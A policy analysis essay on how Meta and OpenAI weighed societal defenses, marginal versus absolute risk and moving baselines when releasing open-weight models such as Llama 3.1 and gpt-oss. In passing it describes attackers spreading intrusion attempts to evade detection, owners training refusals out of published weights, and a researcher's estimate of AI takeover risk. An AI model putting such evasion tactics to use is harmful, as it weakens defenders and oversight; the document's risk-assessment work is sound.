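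Meta's Delphi process also removed information about the specialists' initial disagreement over the controls, which would have shown how uncertain that part of the assessment was. The process makes scores more consistent, but specialists can agree on a mistaken view of enforcement.

The Center for AI Policy's criticism of Meta did not cover the assumed controls. That point follows from Meta's own description of the scoring.

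### Biology tests that end at release

OpenAI's biology tests may also account for the same controls, though less clearly. According to Wallace and colleagues, the long-answer questions in Gryphon Free Response cover five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A grading guide for an acquisition question might require the model to deal with suppliers' checks, or it might accept an answer that those checks would defeat. Readers cannot tell which without the guides, so the table lists this case as only possibly implicit.

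Meta's scenarios end when the attacker delivers the agent, and OpenAI's questions end when the attacker releases it. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology stops earlier, at helping novices create a known threat. None of them covers what happens after an attack, when doctors may recognize unusual cases and health services may have treatments in stock. These responses count as remedies in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme.

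Leaving out remedies such as medical care is usually cautious, because it leads a developer to overestimate the harm from a successful attack. This is not true if the model could help an attacker get around those remedies. For example, a model that helped an attacker choose an agent for which a country had no treatment would increase the harm from each successful attack, and a test that stops at the agent's release would miss the increase.

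### Hacking tests without defenders

Meta's automated hacking tests largely left defenses out. In the phishing test, Llama 3.1 exchanged messages with a simulated victim, and another copy of Llama judged the outcome. It rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts as successful and 14% of the 405B model's. Each attempt began after the message had reached the victim, so no email filter could block it. If filters hypothetically stopped 90% of such messages, the 70B model's success rate would fall to 2.4% of messages sent.

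Meta ran 20 automated attacks with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B model against a machine with known flaws, and all of them failed. The machine was like one whose owner had not updated it, so a well-maintained network should be harder to break into.

The phishing rates are a poor guide to real success rates because real messages have to get past filters, which were missing from the test. The missing defenses also make the failed attacks stronger evidence of the models' limits, since the models failed even on an easy target. But with no success in only 23 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level.

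### OpenAI's 367 attempts

OpenAI came closer to stating what it assumed about cyber defense. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and so upset "the current offense/defense balance". On that view, the threat model includes today's defenders, and an AI system becomes dangerous when it helps attackers outpace them. But they do not describe the balance or estimate how much attackers would have to improve to upset it.

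They rely on defenders again when they judge that needing 367 tries per hacking challenge is "likely a deterrent" for attackers who want to stay undetected on live systems. This can be true only if someone monitors the system, recognizes the failed attempts and can respond.

How much protection this gives depends on how likely defenders are to notice each attempt. If they notice each one independently with probability q, an attacker makes 367 attempts unnoticed with probability (1 − q)³⁶⁷.

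| Chance of noticing one attempt | Chance that 367 attempts go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 96% |

A bank with a security team may well notice one attempt in a hundred, and an attacker would then almost certainly be detected. A small charity, however, may have nobody monitoring for attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite no detection rate for either, so their judgment is plausible for some targets and doubtful for others.

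Attackers also have ways to avoid making 367 attempts on one system:

- They can rehearse. After finding a flaw in open-source code on a private machine, an attacker might need only one attempt on a live system that runs the same code.
- They can pick easy targets. The figure of 367 applies to reaching an average of 75% across the whole set of challenges, some of which the model solves much sooner.
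- They can spread their attempts. Someone who does not care which company to rob could try hundreds of companies once each. Each company would then see a single failure. Defenders might still spot the pattern if they shared information, which is one of the defenses that Bernardi and colleagues recommend against attacks on critical infrastructure.

The deterrent therefore works best against an attacker who wants one particular, well-monitored target and cannot copy the target's software. This case is important because it includes attacks on many power companies and government agencies. It excludes much ordinary cybercrime, but OpenAI was mainly concerned with catastrophic harm.

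OpenAI based its conclusion mainly on the model's test scores, not on this deterrent. Its remark about live systems addresses a narrower concern, that persistence could make up for limited skill. The remark is the most specific of the companies' statements about societal defenses, and it at least makes clear what OpenAI would have to measure to support it.

### A call for future defenses

Wallace and colleagues write at the end of their paper that even small open models may reach High capability if AI keeps improving at a similar pace. They expect developers to need new methods to keep releases safe, such as ways to stop users from training a model toward certain tasks. They also call for broader investment in technologies that make society more resilient to biological, cyber and other threats.

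In terms of the earlier formula, the paper recommends raising the share of capable attempts that society's defenses stop, and doing so before more capable models arrive. It does not name any defenses that were working in August 2025 or explain how much they reduced the expected harm. The passage therefore does not show that OpenAI had weighed existing defenses and found them good enough for gpt-oss.

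The call for investment is also some evidence against any claim that today's protections are strong. If OpenAI believed that existing controls would stop most attackers who had a High-capability model, it would have less reason to ask for new controls. The more natural interpretation is that OpenAI considered gpt-oss too weak to need stronger defenses.

### OpenAI's 2024 comment to NTIA

Before it decided to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI (2024) had set out the same idea more fully in a March 2024 comment to NTIA, which was collecting views for its report on open weights. OpenAI thought the lack of dependable safeguards around open models made little difference at the time, since even its own most capable models did not rate as especially risky.

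For a future model that would pose severe risks, OpenAI wrote that making an open release safer may depend on "increasing the resilience of the external environment into which the model is released". It gave examples:

- Operators of critical infrastructure could get early access to a model and use it to improve their defenses.
- Companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids could screen orders more effectively.
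- Public health systems could become better at identifying outbreaks of new pathogens.

Two of these three defenses have nothing to do with AI, as OpenAI noted about the biological ones. They correspond closely to gaps in the table above. OpenAI's comment therefore shows that, more than a year before it released gpt-oss, it knew which societal defenses mattered, even though it did not evaluate them for that release.

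OpenAI also described how a developer could give defenders time. If tests showed a severe risk, the developer could notify infrastructure providers before a wide release, or offer the model only through an API at first. OpenAI compared this with responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw keep it quiet until others have had a chance to fix it. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with smaller versions and publishing the full model after it saw no significant misuse.

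The comparison with responsible disclosure is imperfect because weaknesses in a country's hospitals can't be fixed by issuing an update. A software company can usually fix a flaw that way, and it knows when the update is ready. OpenAI did not say how much resilience would be enough for a release, or who would judge that society had reached it.

According to OpenAI, gpt-oss stayed below High capability and so never met the condition in the company's comment to NTIA. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 was therefore consistent with that comment. OpenAI had also offered o3, a more capable model, through its products before it published gpt-oss, which gave defenders some time to prepare for models of that strength. Wallace and colleagues do not claim this as an advantage or report whether defenders used the time.

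OpenAI also wrote in its comment that it and Microsoft had identified and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if the groups had run open weights on their own hardware. A company that hosts a model can discover attackers and warn others. Defenders lose those warnings when weights are public, so a release can weaken detection even if the model gives no advice on how to avoid it.

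### Zuckerberg's argument about well-resourced defenders

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, relied on societal defenses more openly than the company's technical paper did. In a July 2024 letter on open source, he argued in general terms that when both sides have capable AI, well-resourced institutions would be able to check weaker attackers. Meta did not connect this argument to the results of its weapons study or its hacking tests.

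The argument is strongest in cybersecurity. A large company can run a model over all of its code, find flaws and repair them before an attacker with less computing power finds the same ones. Bernardi and colleagues similarly expect widely available models to lag behind the most advanced ones, which would let defenders use the better models to fix vulnerabilities first. As an example of government preparation, they cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding vulnerabilities to spread.

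But their version depends on defenders having better models than the ones anyone can download. Meta described Llama 3.1 405B as competitive with the best closed models, and DeepSeek made a similar claim for R1. As open releases get closer to the frontier, that advantage shrinks, and the argument depends more on defenders having greater resources and using them. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so institutions that buy access to the leading closed models and act quickly may keep some advantage.

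In Meta's exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Llama 3.1 did no better than common tools that do not use language models. Meta could cite this as evidence that the model adds little for attackers. But defenders would also gain little from using it for that task, which weakens the argument that releasing the model improves defense.

In biology, institutions gain less protection from having more computing power. A government can use AI to design a vaccine, but it still has to test, manufacture and distribute it while people are falling ill. Checks on orders for dangerous materials depend more on suppliers and rules than on computing. In any field, the institutions with the most resources are often not the ones under attack. A national intelligence agency may be able to outmatch a criminal group, but the local hospital that the group holds to ransom cannot.

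Zuckerberg later became more guarded. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that he had called for this care because of the risks of "personal superintelligence", his term for very advanced AI that would serve individuals. His 2024 argument that well-resourced institutions could check weaker attackers evidently has a limit, because if they always could, more capable models would be no reason to hold weights back. Meta's assessment of Llama 3.1 does not indicate where that limit is.

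### What the critics examined

Bernardi and colleagues argue that supporters of open release have a particular interest in societal defenses, because without them the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness. Such defenses could let society keep more of the benefits of open models. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights therefore has good reason to find out which defenses work and to help pay for more.

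They describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures whether it helps. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. By that standard, a list of defenses is only a start, because someone must also check whether they work. The cycle can also be slow. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while companies released Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss about a year apart.

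Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give society more time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They also note that a limited release can fail, as when Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Starting with an API gives a developer more control than sharing the weights with a small group, which may give society very little extra time.

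The paper dates from May 2024, before all three releases, and its examples illustrate the framework without claiming that any particular defense would succeed. Readers can use it to question the companies' assumptions, but it does not evaluate them.

Casper and colleagues wrote after the releases but limited themselves to technical safeguards, such as filtering training data or making a model harder to retrain. They left usage policies, incident reporting and identity checks on customers out of scope, but stressed that these may still be crucial. Their most direct comment on a release is that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. This counts in OpenAI's favor, but the tests concern the model's capability rather than society's defenses.

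Casper and colleagues' account of monitoring helps explain why evidence about societal defenses is so scarce. People share, modify and rename copies of an open model, so researchers struggle to see who uses it and for what, and where best to intervene. The paper describes tools that might help, including watermarks inside the weights and statistical methods that reconstruct which model descends from which. If investigators could tell which model a criminal had used, they could begin to count real cases of misuse and see which defenses had stopped them. Many of these methods are still immature, and users can disable some watermarks.

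The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which takes the broadest view of the three, judges that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. That judgment is a reason to doubt any argument for release that relies heavily on those efforts. It does not settle how strict Meta's specialists should have assumed material controls to be, or how often network defenders would detect gpt-oss operating. Neither Bernardi and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues examined those assumptions.

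### Whether a developer could measure these defenses

A developer might reply that it cannot measure a nation's defenses. Governments hold much of the relevant information, some of it secret, and an AI company has no special knowledge of border controls or hospital capacity. The developer might add that it does not need to measure these defenses separately, because a test under realistic conditions already includes their effect.

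Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, accept part of this. They write that governments are well placed to collect data on preparedness, while developers know more about what their models can do. But they want developers to use such data in their assessments before release, and they propose a way to organize it for a country:

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or easy access to weapons materials.
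- Coping capacity covers what helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or training more cybersecurity staff.

Each heading needs indicators that someone can count or look up. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether this was practical by trying it on Australia with public sources. They found useful data on health security in an international index that publishes its component scores, but they found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail and often struggled to get current figures. Their main problem was that they had neither an agreed level of adequate resilience nor comparable scores for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's defenses were good enough.

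The exercise still found that Australia could strengthen its medical stockpiles, introduce screening for purchases of chemical and biological materials, and close gaps in its cybersecurity workforce. A small team was able to identify missing or weak defenses, although it could not estimate how many attacks they would stop. The developers' reply is therefore only half right. They cannot be expected to calculate a national success rate for defenses, but they could check whether a defense they rely on exists in the countries they have in mind.

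Open weights make it harder to assess defenses country by country. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust a model's safeguards to suit how prepared each jurisdiction is, for example by changing what the model refuses. A company can do that while it hosts the model, but once it publishes the weights, people everywhere have the same files and can remove the refusals. An attacker may also be able to buy materials in a country with weak controls and use them in one with strong controls. Strong defenses in the developer's own country therefore give only limited assurance that an open release is safe if defenses are weak elsewhere.

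In principle, realistic tests already include defenses, but the tests by Meta, OpenAI, and Hong and colleagues gave no outside supplier or investigator an opportunity to stop anyone. Meta's teams wrote plans, and OpenAI's models answered questions and attacked simulated systems. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used real equipment, but the researchers had stocked the materials in advance. A test could include suppliers' defenses if volunteers tried to order harmless substitutes from real suppliers, with legal permission and without warning the staff who check orders. The volunteers' success rate would then reflect the actual checks, and a developer could compare people with and without the model.

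Even after a realistic test, a developer would need to explain how much the result depends on existing controls. Suppose two plans each have a 5% chance of success. The first has a 50% chance of working technically and a 10% chance of getting past controls. The second has a 10% chance of working technically and a 50% chance of getting past controls. If the controls disappeared, the first would succeed 50% of the time and the second 10%. If a developer reports only the combined figure, nobody can update the assessment when defenses change, which matters for weights that will circulate for years.

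Developers could deal with much of this without national data. Meta could have asked its specialists to score every plan twice, first assuming that suppliers check orders reliably and then assuming that they do not. OpenAI could have stated how often defenders would have to notice an intrusion for 367 attempts to be a real deterrent. Comparing the conclusions under weak and strong defenses would show readers whether the release depended on a defense and, if so, which one.

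## How the baseline moves: small steps, absolute limits and written rules

Developers assess defenses and rival models as they stand at the time, and each open-weight release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and later developers can compare their own models with gpt-oss. If each developer has to show only that its model adds little to the baseline, a series of releases can raise the baseline a great deal even though every release passes the test.

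### Five releases of four points

Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on a test of hazardous capability, and that a model becomes dangerous at 60. Developers' only rule is that a new open model must score less than 5 points above the best one already available. The table applies the earlier formula with 100 attempted attacks a year, defenses that stop 80% of capable attempts, and a chance of gaining the capability that doubles with every 4 points. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

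| Release | Score | Chance of gaining the capability | Expected successes a year | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 0.5% | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 44 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 48 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 52 | 4% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 56 | 8% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 16% | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Five releases that each add 4 points reach the danger level, and each one obeys the rule. The rule slows the rise a little, since four steps of less than 5 points could not cover the distance, but it never requires anyone to stop.

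The first and fifth releases are both 4-point steps, but the fifth adds 16 times as much expected harm. A developer who reports progress in test points would describe both steps the same way. Defenses could offset the increase, but to keep expected successes at 0.1, they would have to stop about 99.4% of capable attempts by the fifth release, up from 80%.

The releases can come from more than one company. If two developers take turns, each compares its new model with the other's latest and finds a gap of 4 points. The gap between each developer's new model and its own previous one is 8 points, which would break the rule. But neither developer has a reason to report that gap if the rule requires a comparison only with the best model available.

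Measurement error makes small steps even harder to catch. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI note that some of their tests have confidence intervals several percentage points wide, which makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. If each score has a margin of error of 4 points, the difference between two scores has a margin of about 5.7. A 4-point step would fall within that margin, but comparing the fifth model with the starting point would clearly show the full 20-point difference.

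### OpenAI's warning and its remedy

OpenAI described this problem in its paper on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk of that release to be small, but warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's scheme. They propose that developers judge absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

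In the invented example, an absolute limit of 60 would block the fifth release, however small the step. A developer could get the same result by requiring every new model to stay within 20 points of the one that scored 40. A careful developer would set either limit somewhat lower to allow for the margin of error, since a model that scores 57 could have a true score of 61.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against both an absolute limit and existing technology. Its researchers wrote that they emphasized the comparison with existing technology more than in earlier OpenAI releases, because a developer can do little after publishing weights. That reasoning is odd, because a model's total danger also matters more when nobody can recall it. Copies will still be around when better tools and more determined users arrive.

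An absolute limit works only if developers keep to it when a rival does not. If one company stops at 56 and another publishes a model that scores 60, the dangerous capability is in circulation anyway, and the first company has a commercial reason to abandon its limit. Mowshowitz saw this weakness in OpenAI's pair of tests. He pointed out that as irresponsible developers "ratchet up their capabilities, you get to do so as well", and that much depends on the meaning of "substantially". In his view, OpenAI had released a model that was better than existing ones but "insufficiently more effective" to count as a problem, and the next developer could then do the same.

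### Comparison models that nobody had assessed

The step rule has another defect, which is that if some developers ignore it, the least careful one sets the limit for everyone else. Suppose the best open model scores 40 and a company that does no safety testing publishes one that scores 50. A careful developer that had been limited to scores below 45 may now release a model that scores just under 55.

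Something close to this happened when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release, so the models OpenAI used for comparison had evidently not passed an assessment like the one it ran on gpt-oss. Mowshowitz complained that Meta and DeepSeek do not visibly consider what malicious fine-tuning could do with their models when they publish them.

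OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss adds little depends on what attackers can already download, regardless of how carefully DeepSeek tested R1-0528. But the comparison cannot show that gpt-oss is safe enough to publish, because nobody established that the models it was compared with were safe enough.

A poorly tested baseline can also distort the estimate of added risk. If a rival model's developer trained it on questions like those in the test, for example, its score may overstate what an attacker could do with it, and the new model would then add more risk than the scores suggest. OpenAI's decision not to fine-tune the rival models has the opposite effect, because it tends to understate what an attacker could do with them. Without comparable assessments, nobody can say which error is larger.

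### The case for matching what is already available

Withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equal one, and it deprives legitimate users of the model's benefits. Mowshowitz, who opposed the release of gpt-oss on other grounds, accepted much of this. He wrote that once someone else has made the situation dangerous, matching them "doesn't make it that much worse". He added that a rule of "no better at all" would have to be a norm among developers, since one company cannot create it alone.

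This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a single company to hold back while others publish. It is weaker than it looks as a defense of the whole series, because at every step in the invented example a developer went beyond what was available. For example, when a developer published the first model to score 60, no available model scored that high.

A leading developer might reply that a rival will soon publish an equal model anyway. Withholding the model would then only delay the added risk. In the table, the fifth release adds 1.6 expected successes a year, so if a rival would follow in three months, waiting prevents about 0.4 of them. That is a modest reduction, but the delay would do more good if defenders used the time, or if the rival was waiting to see what the first developer did. The developer's reply assumes that each company's decision has no effect on the others, which is doubtful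 because companies in this industry watch one another closely.

Competition gives developers reasons to keep releasing open models. In *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models designed to run on a laptop, in August 2026. Mark Zuckerberg published an accompanying essay in favor of American open-source AI. Nolan described his position as a challenge to open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had come "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". A company that sees open release as a contest with foreign rivals will not readily accept a rule that lets it match their models but not surpass them.

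### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for gpt-oss

Few people have quantified the harm from a particular open release. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, did so for gpt-oss. He guessed that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but would prevent more deaths than it caused over the longer term. He tentatively supported the release, though the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it.

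The figure of about 2,000 expected deaths is an average over possible outcomes. In most of them nobody dies, and a small chance of a pandemic accounts for much of the total. If a release raises the probability of a pandemic that kills 30 million people (Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19) by 1 in 15,000, it adds 2,000 expected deaths. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because Greenblatt did not show how he arrived at the 2,000 figure.

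The estimate is also marginal, meaning that it counts only the additional deaths from releasing gpt-oss. Greenblatt wrote that it would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if all the others were at least as safe as OpenAI. Attackers would then have fewer alternatives, and more of the harm would depend on gpt-oss. This method therefore assigns fewer deaths to OpenAI when its rivals are less careful, even though nobody is safer as a result. If two equally dangerous open models were available, each developer could truthfully say that withholding its own would have saved almost no one.

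Greenblatt saw this limitation in OpenAI's tests. He thought they gave fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological weapons, but did not rule out High capability. He thought the overall level of risk mattered more than this comparison for avoiding a race to the bottom.

A few months earlier, he had made a much larger estimate for a different comparison. He thought that if companies published the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, around 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if such models stayed closed and well protected. He based this mostly on a rise of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, a rise of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the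 rest has to come from a larger rise or deadlier pandemics. He stressed that the numbers were very uncertain.

Greenblatt still thought that open release at that level was probably beneficial, because he expected it to reduce the risk of AI systems eventually taking over from humans, which he put at roughly 30%. Open weights let outside researchers retrain models and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He judged that without the reduction in takeover risk, open release would do more harm than good, with expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. A reader who thinks a takeover is unlikely, or that open weights do little to prevent one, could accept his estimate of the deaths and still oppose the release.

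One commenter disputed the benefit to safety research, writing that safety researchers had hardly used the full DeepSeek-R1 and V3 weights and mostly worked with much smaller models. If that is right, developers could publish small models and keep the most capable ones closed with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt disclosed his own interest, noting that his organization would probably find gpt-oss useful.

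Another commenter doubted that there would be many attackers, since terrorists seldom choose the methods that would do the most damage for the least effort. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of capable bioterrorists substantially reduces the risk, but he worried that a few well-publicized incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States. Imitators would raise the number of attempts in the formula, a number the companies held fixed in their tests.

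He was also more explicit about societal defenses than the companies. For his larger estimate, he assumed that protections such as much better screening of DNA orders were not in place, and he expected the estimate to fall if governments introduced them. He wanted any company that publishes such a model to remove virology from its training data and to campaign publicly for better screening. These are one person's judgments, without a published calculation behind them, but a reader can change an assumption about defenses and see which way the estimate moves.

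### Meta's rules of 2025 and 2026

Meta and OpenAI have both written down how they will judge dangerous capabilities, and the details of their definitions set the baseline. Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* that February, about six months after releasing Llama 3.1. The highest level, Critical, applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta explained that such a scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

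If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would be Critical under a literal reading of Meta's definition, because the attacker could use the other one. The next level, High, applied to a model that gave "significant uplift" toward a scenario. Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who already have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so measured uplift would also shrink as other companies released models. Meta had no numerical threshold for significant uplift. It said the science was not yet good enough to set one and left the decision to senior staff.

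Even Meta's list of outcomes depended on the baseline. An outcome qualified only if nobody could currently bring it about "with existing tools and resources". If another company's open model made an outcome possible, a strict reader could argue that it no longer belonged on the list. Meta may not have intended this, and it expected the listed outcomes to last longer than the capabilities of any model.

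Meta replaced these rules on April 7, 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) changes several of the definitions:

| Point | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | The model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
| An outcome is new if nobody could cause it with | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
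| Comparison group in uplift studies | Has existing AI models | Has existing AI models |
| Response to a High model | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response to a Critical model | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |

Meta's new main standard can still apply when several models are equally capable, because it defines a substantial contribution as being "a material factor" in an outcome, and more than one model can be a material factor. Meta also leaves general-purpose AI out of its test for new outcomes, so rival releases don't shorten the list of outcomes that count as new. The comparison group in uplift studies still moves, however, so Meta could find a substantial contribution by one method and little uplift by another.

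The 2025 rules also let Meta release a High model after reducing its risk through mitigations, so the changes to the last two rows may be less of a retreat than they appear. For open weights, it matters which mitigations count. Meta now says it will consider attackers who continue training a published model. It will also train a model in hazardous subjects itself before releasing the weights, to estimate the upper limit of the model's capability, which resembles OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Mitigations that survive such training are hard to find, so applying the rule strictly could keep a High model closed. However, Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or responds safely to at least 80% of hazardous requests, and at least 40% under typical attacks. Those figures have little bearing on a copy whose owner has trained the refusals away.

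### Where Meta counts societal defenses

Both versions say, in nearly identical words, that Meta "may" consider barriers to misuse, such as the need for computing power, restricted materials or laboratory facilities, but neither requires it to. Readers of a later assessment would need to know whether Meta considered these barriers and how strong it assumed they were.

The 2025 rules gave these barriers a larger role at the top level. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add them as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then drop from Critical to High. An effective control on materials could therefore lower a model's rating. Meta did not say how it would verify that the control works, or what would happen to the rating if the control later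 weakened.

In 2026 Meta openly relies on one societal defense, controls on nuclear materials. It treats nuclear weapons as an emerging area for research rather than one of its main risk categories because, it says, access to materials is "a strong bottleneck", more so than expert information. This argument is plausible and clearer than those the companies offered for Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss, but in making it Meta cites no evidence on how well material controls work.

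Meta has also begun to include defenses in its hacking tests. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, moves on to harder ones. In one type of harder test, Meta would rate a model High if it took over a corporate-scale network "without triggering any alerts/detections from standard defenses in place". Tests of this kind were missing in 2024. Because the test does not compare the model with others, a rival's release cannot change the result. The choice of standard defenses for the test network will matter a great deal, because a hospital with weaker ones would be easier to attack.

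*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the 2025 version of Meta's framework for "very high-level" commitments, very high cyber thresholds and unpromising mitigations. The 2026 version addresses part of this criticism with numbers and named decision-makers.

### OpenAI's fixed baseline and its exception

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a fixed baseline for biology. A model reaches High capability if it gives novices meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That date is before ChatGPT and all the open models in this comparison, so a developer that applies the definition strictly cannot excuse a new model by pointing to DeepSeek-R1. In the invented example, this means measuring every release from the starting point of 40.

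The baselines in the other two areas differ. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect with how its researchers worked in 2024. For cybersecurity, it gives no date and rates a model High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations. A later model cannot remove a bottleneck that open models have already removed, so a series of small steps could avoid meeting this definition, though not the one for biology.

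OpenAI mentions societal defenses mainly as missing or in need of improvement. It describes a Critical biological threat as one that could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards", and asks for contributions to pandemic preparedness and cyber defense once models become dangerous enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, predicts that safety will "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place". OpenAI's definitions of High capability include no estimate of how many attackers existing controls would stop.

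Critics thought OpenAI had left too much of the risk from persuasion for society to handle. The first version of its framework set a Critical level for persuasion, but version 2 does not include persuasion among its risk categories. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the new version, accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But it argues that such a response could not deal with a model at the old Critical level, so OpenAI should still be tracking the risk.

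OpenAI also kept an exception that could let its fixed baseline move again. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. The effect of this condition depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts before the rival's release, overall risk has already increased and the condition is not met. If it starts afterward, OpenAI could loosen its requirements and truthfully say that it had added no risk, so a fixed limit would become relative once a competitor had broken it.

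Like matching, the exception is defensible because strict safeguards at one company achieve less when a dangerous model is freely available elsewhere. It could also allow a series of small steps to resume, this time above the danger level.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Meta's 2026 document replaced the 2025 one, so the standard for judging a new Meta release is now substantial contribution, not unique enablement. Meta has promised to update the document at least every twelve months.

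OpenAI's position is less settled. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. Version 2 of that framework is the right text for understanding the gpt-oss decision, but a less certain guide to how OpenAI would judge an open release in December 2026.

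OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current layers of protection, which include sandboxes, monitoring and controls on the deployed system. This suggests one difficulty with releasing a model's weights, since OpenAI could no longer maintain these layers afterward.

The EU code, published in July 2025, also has a provision on models that are "similarly safe" to another model. As with the company rules, such a provision can stop risk from accumulating only if the reference model has passed a full assessment and each new model stays within the same limit.

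### How much time the lag leaves

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates are mostly shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cited, but the methods differ, so the comparison is not good evidence that the gap is closing.

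The lag between closed and open models determines how much warning people get, not how fast open models improve. Suppose the best closed model gains 12 points a year on the invented test, and open models follow the same path four months behind. The open models will be 4 points lower, but they also gain 12 points a year, so they take 20 months to climb from 40 to 60. They would take just as long if the lag were a year. When a closed model reaches 60, defenders have four months before anyone can download an open model that matches it.

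Four months is enough time to fix many software flaws if the people responsible know about them and act, but it is very little time to pass a law on DNA screening or train a hospital's security staff. It is also short for a company that reviews its framework once a year, because between reviews open models could catch up with the closed frontier as it stood on three successive dates.

The warning is useful only if defenders can learn from the closed model. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding a model back keeps it from attackers, but also from hospitals and software companies that could use it to find their own weaknesses, unless the developer gives those defenders early access. In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI proposed such access for operators of critical infrastructure.
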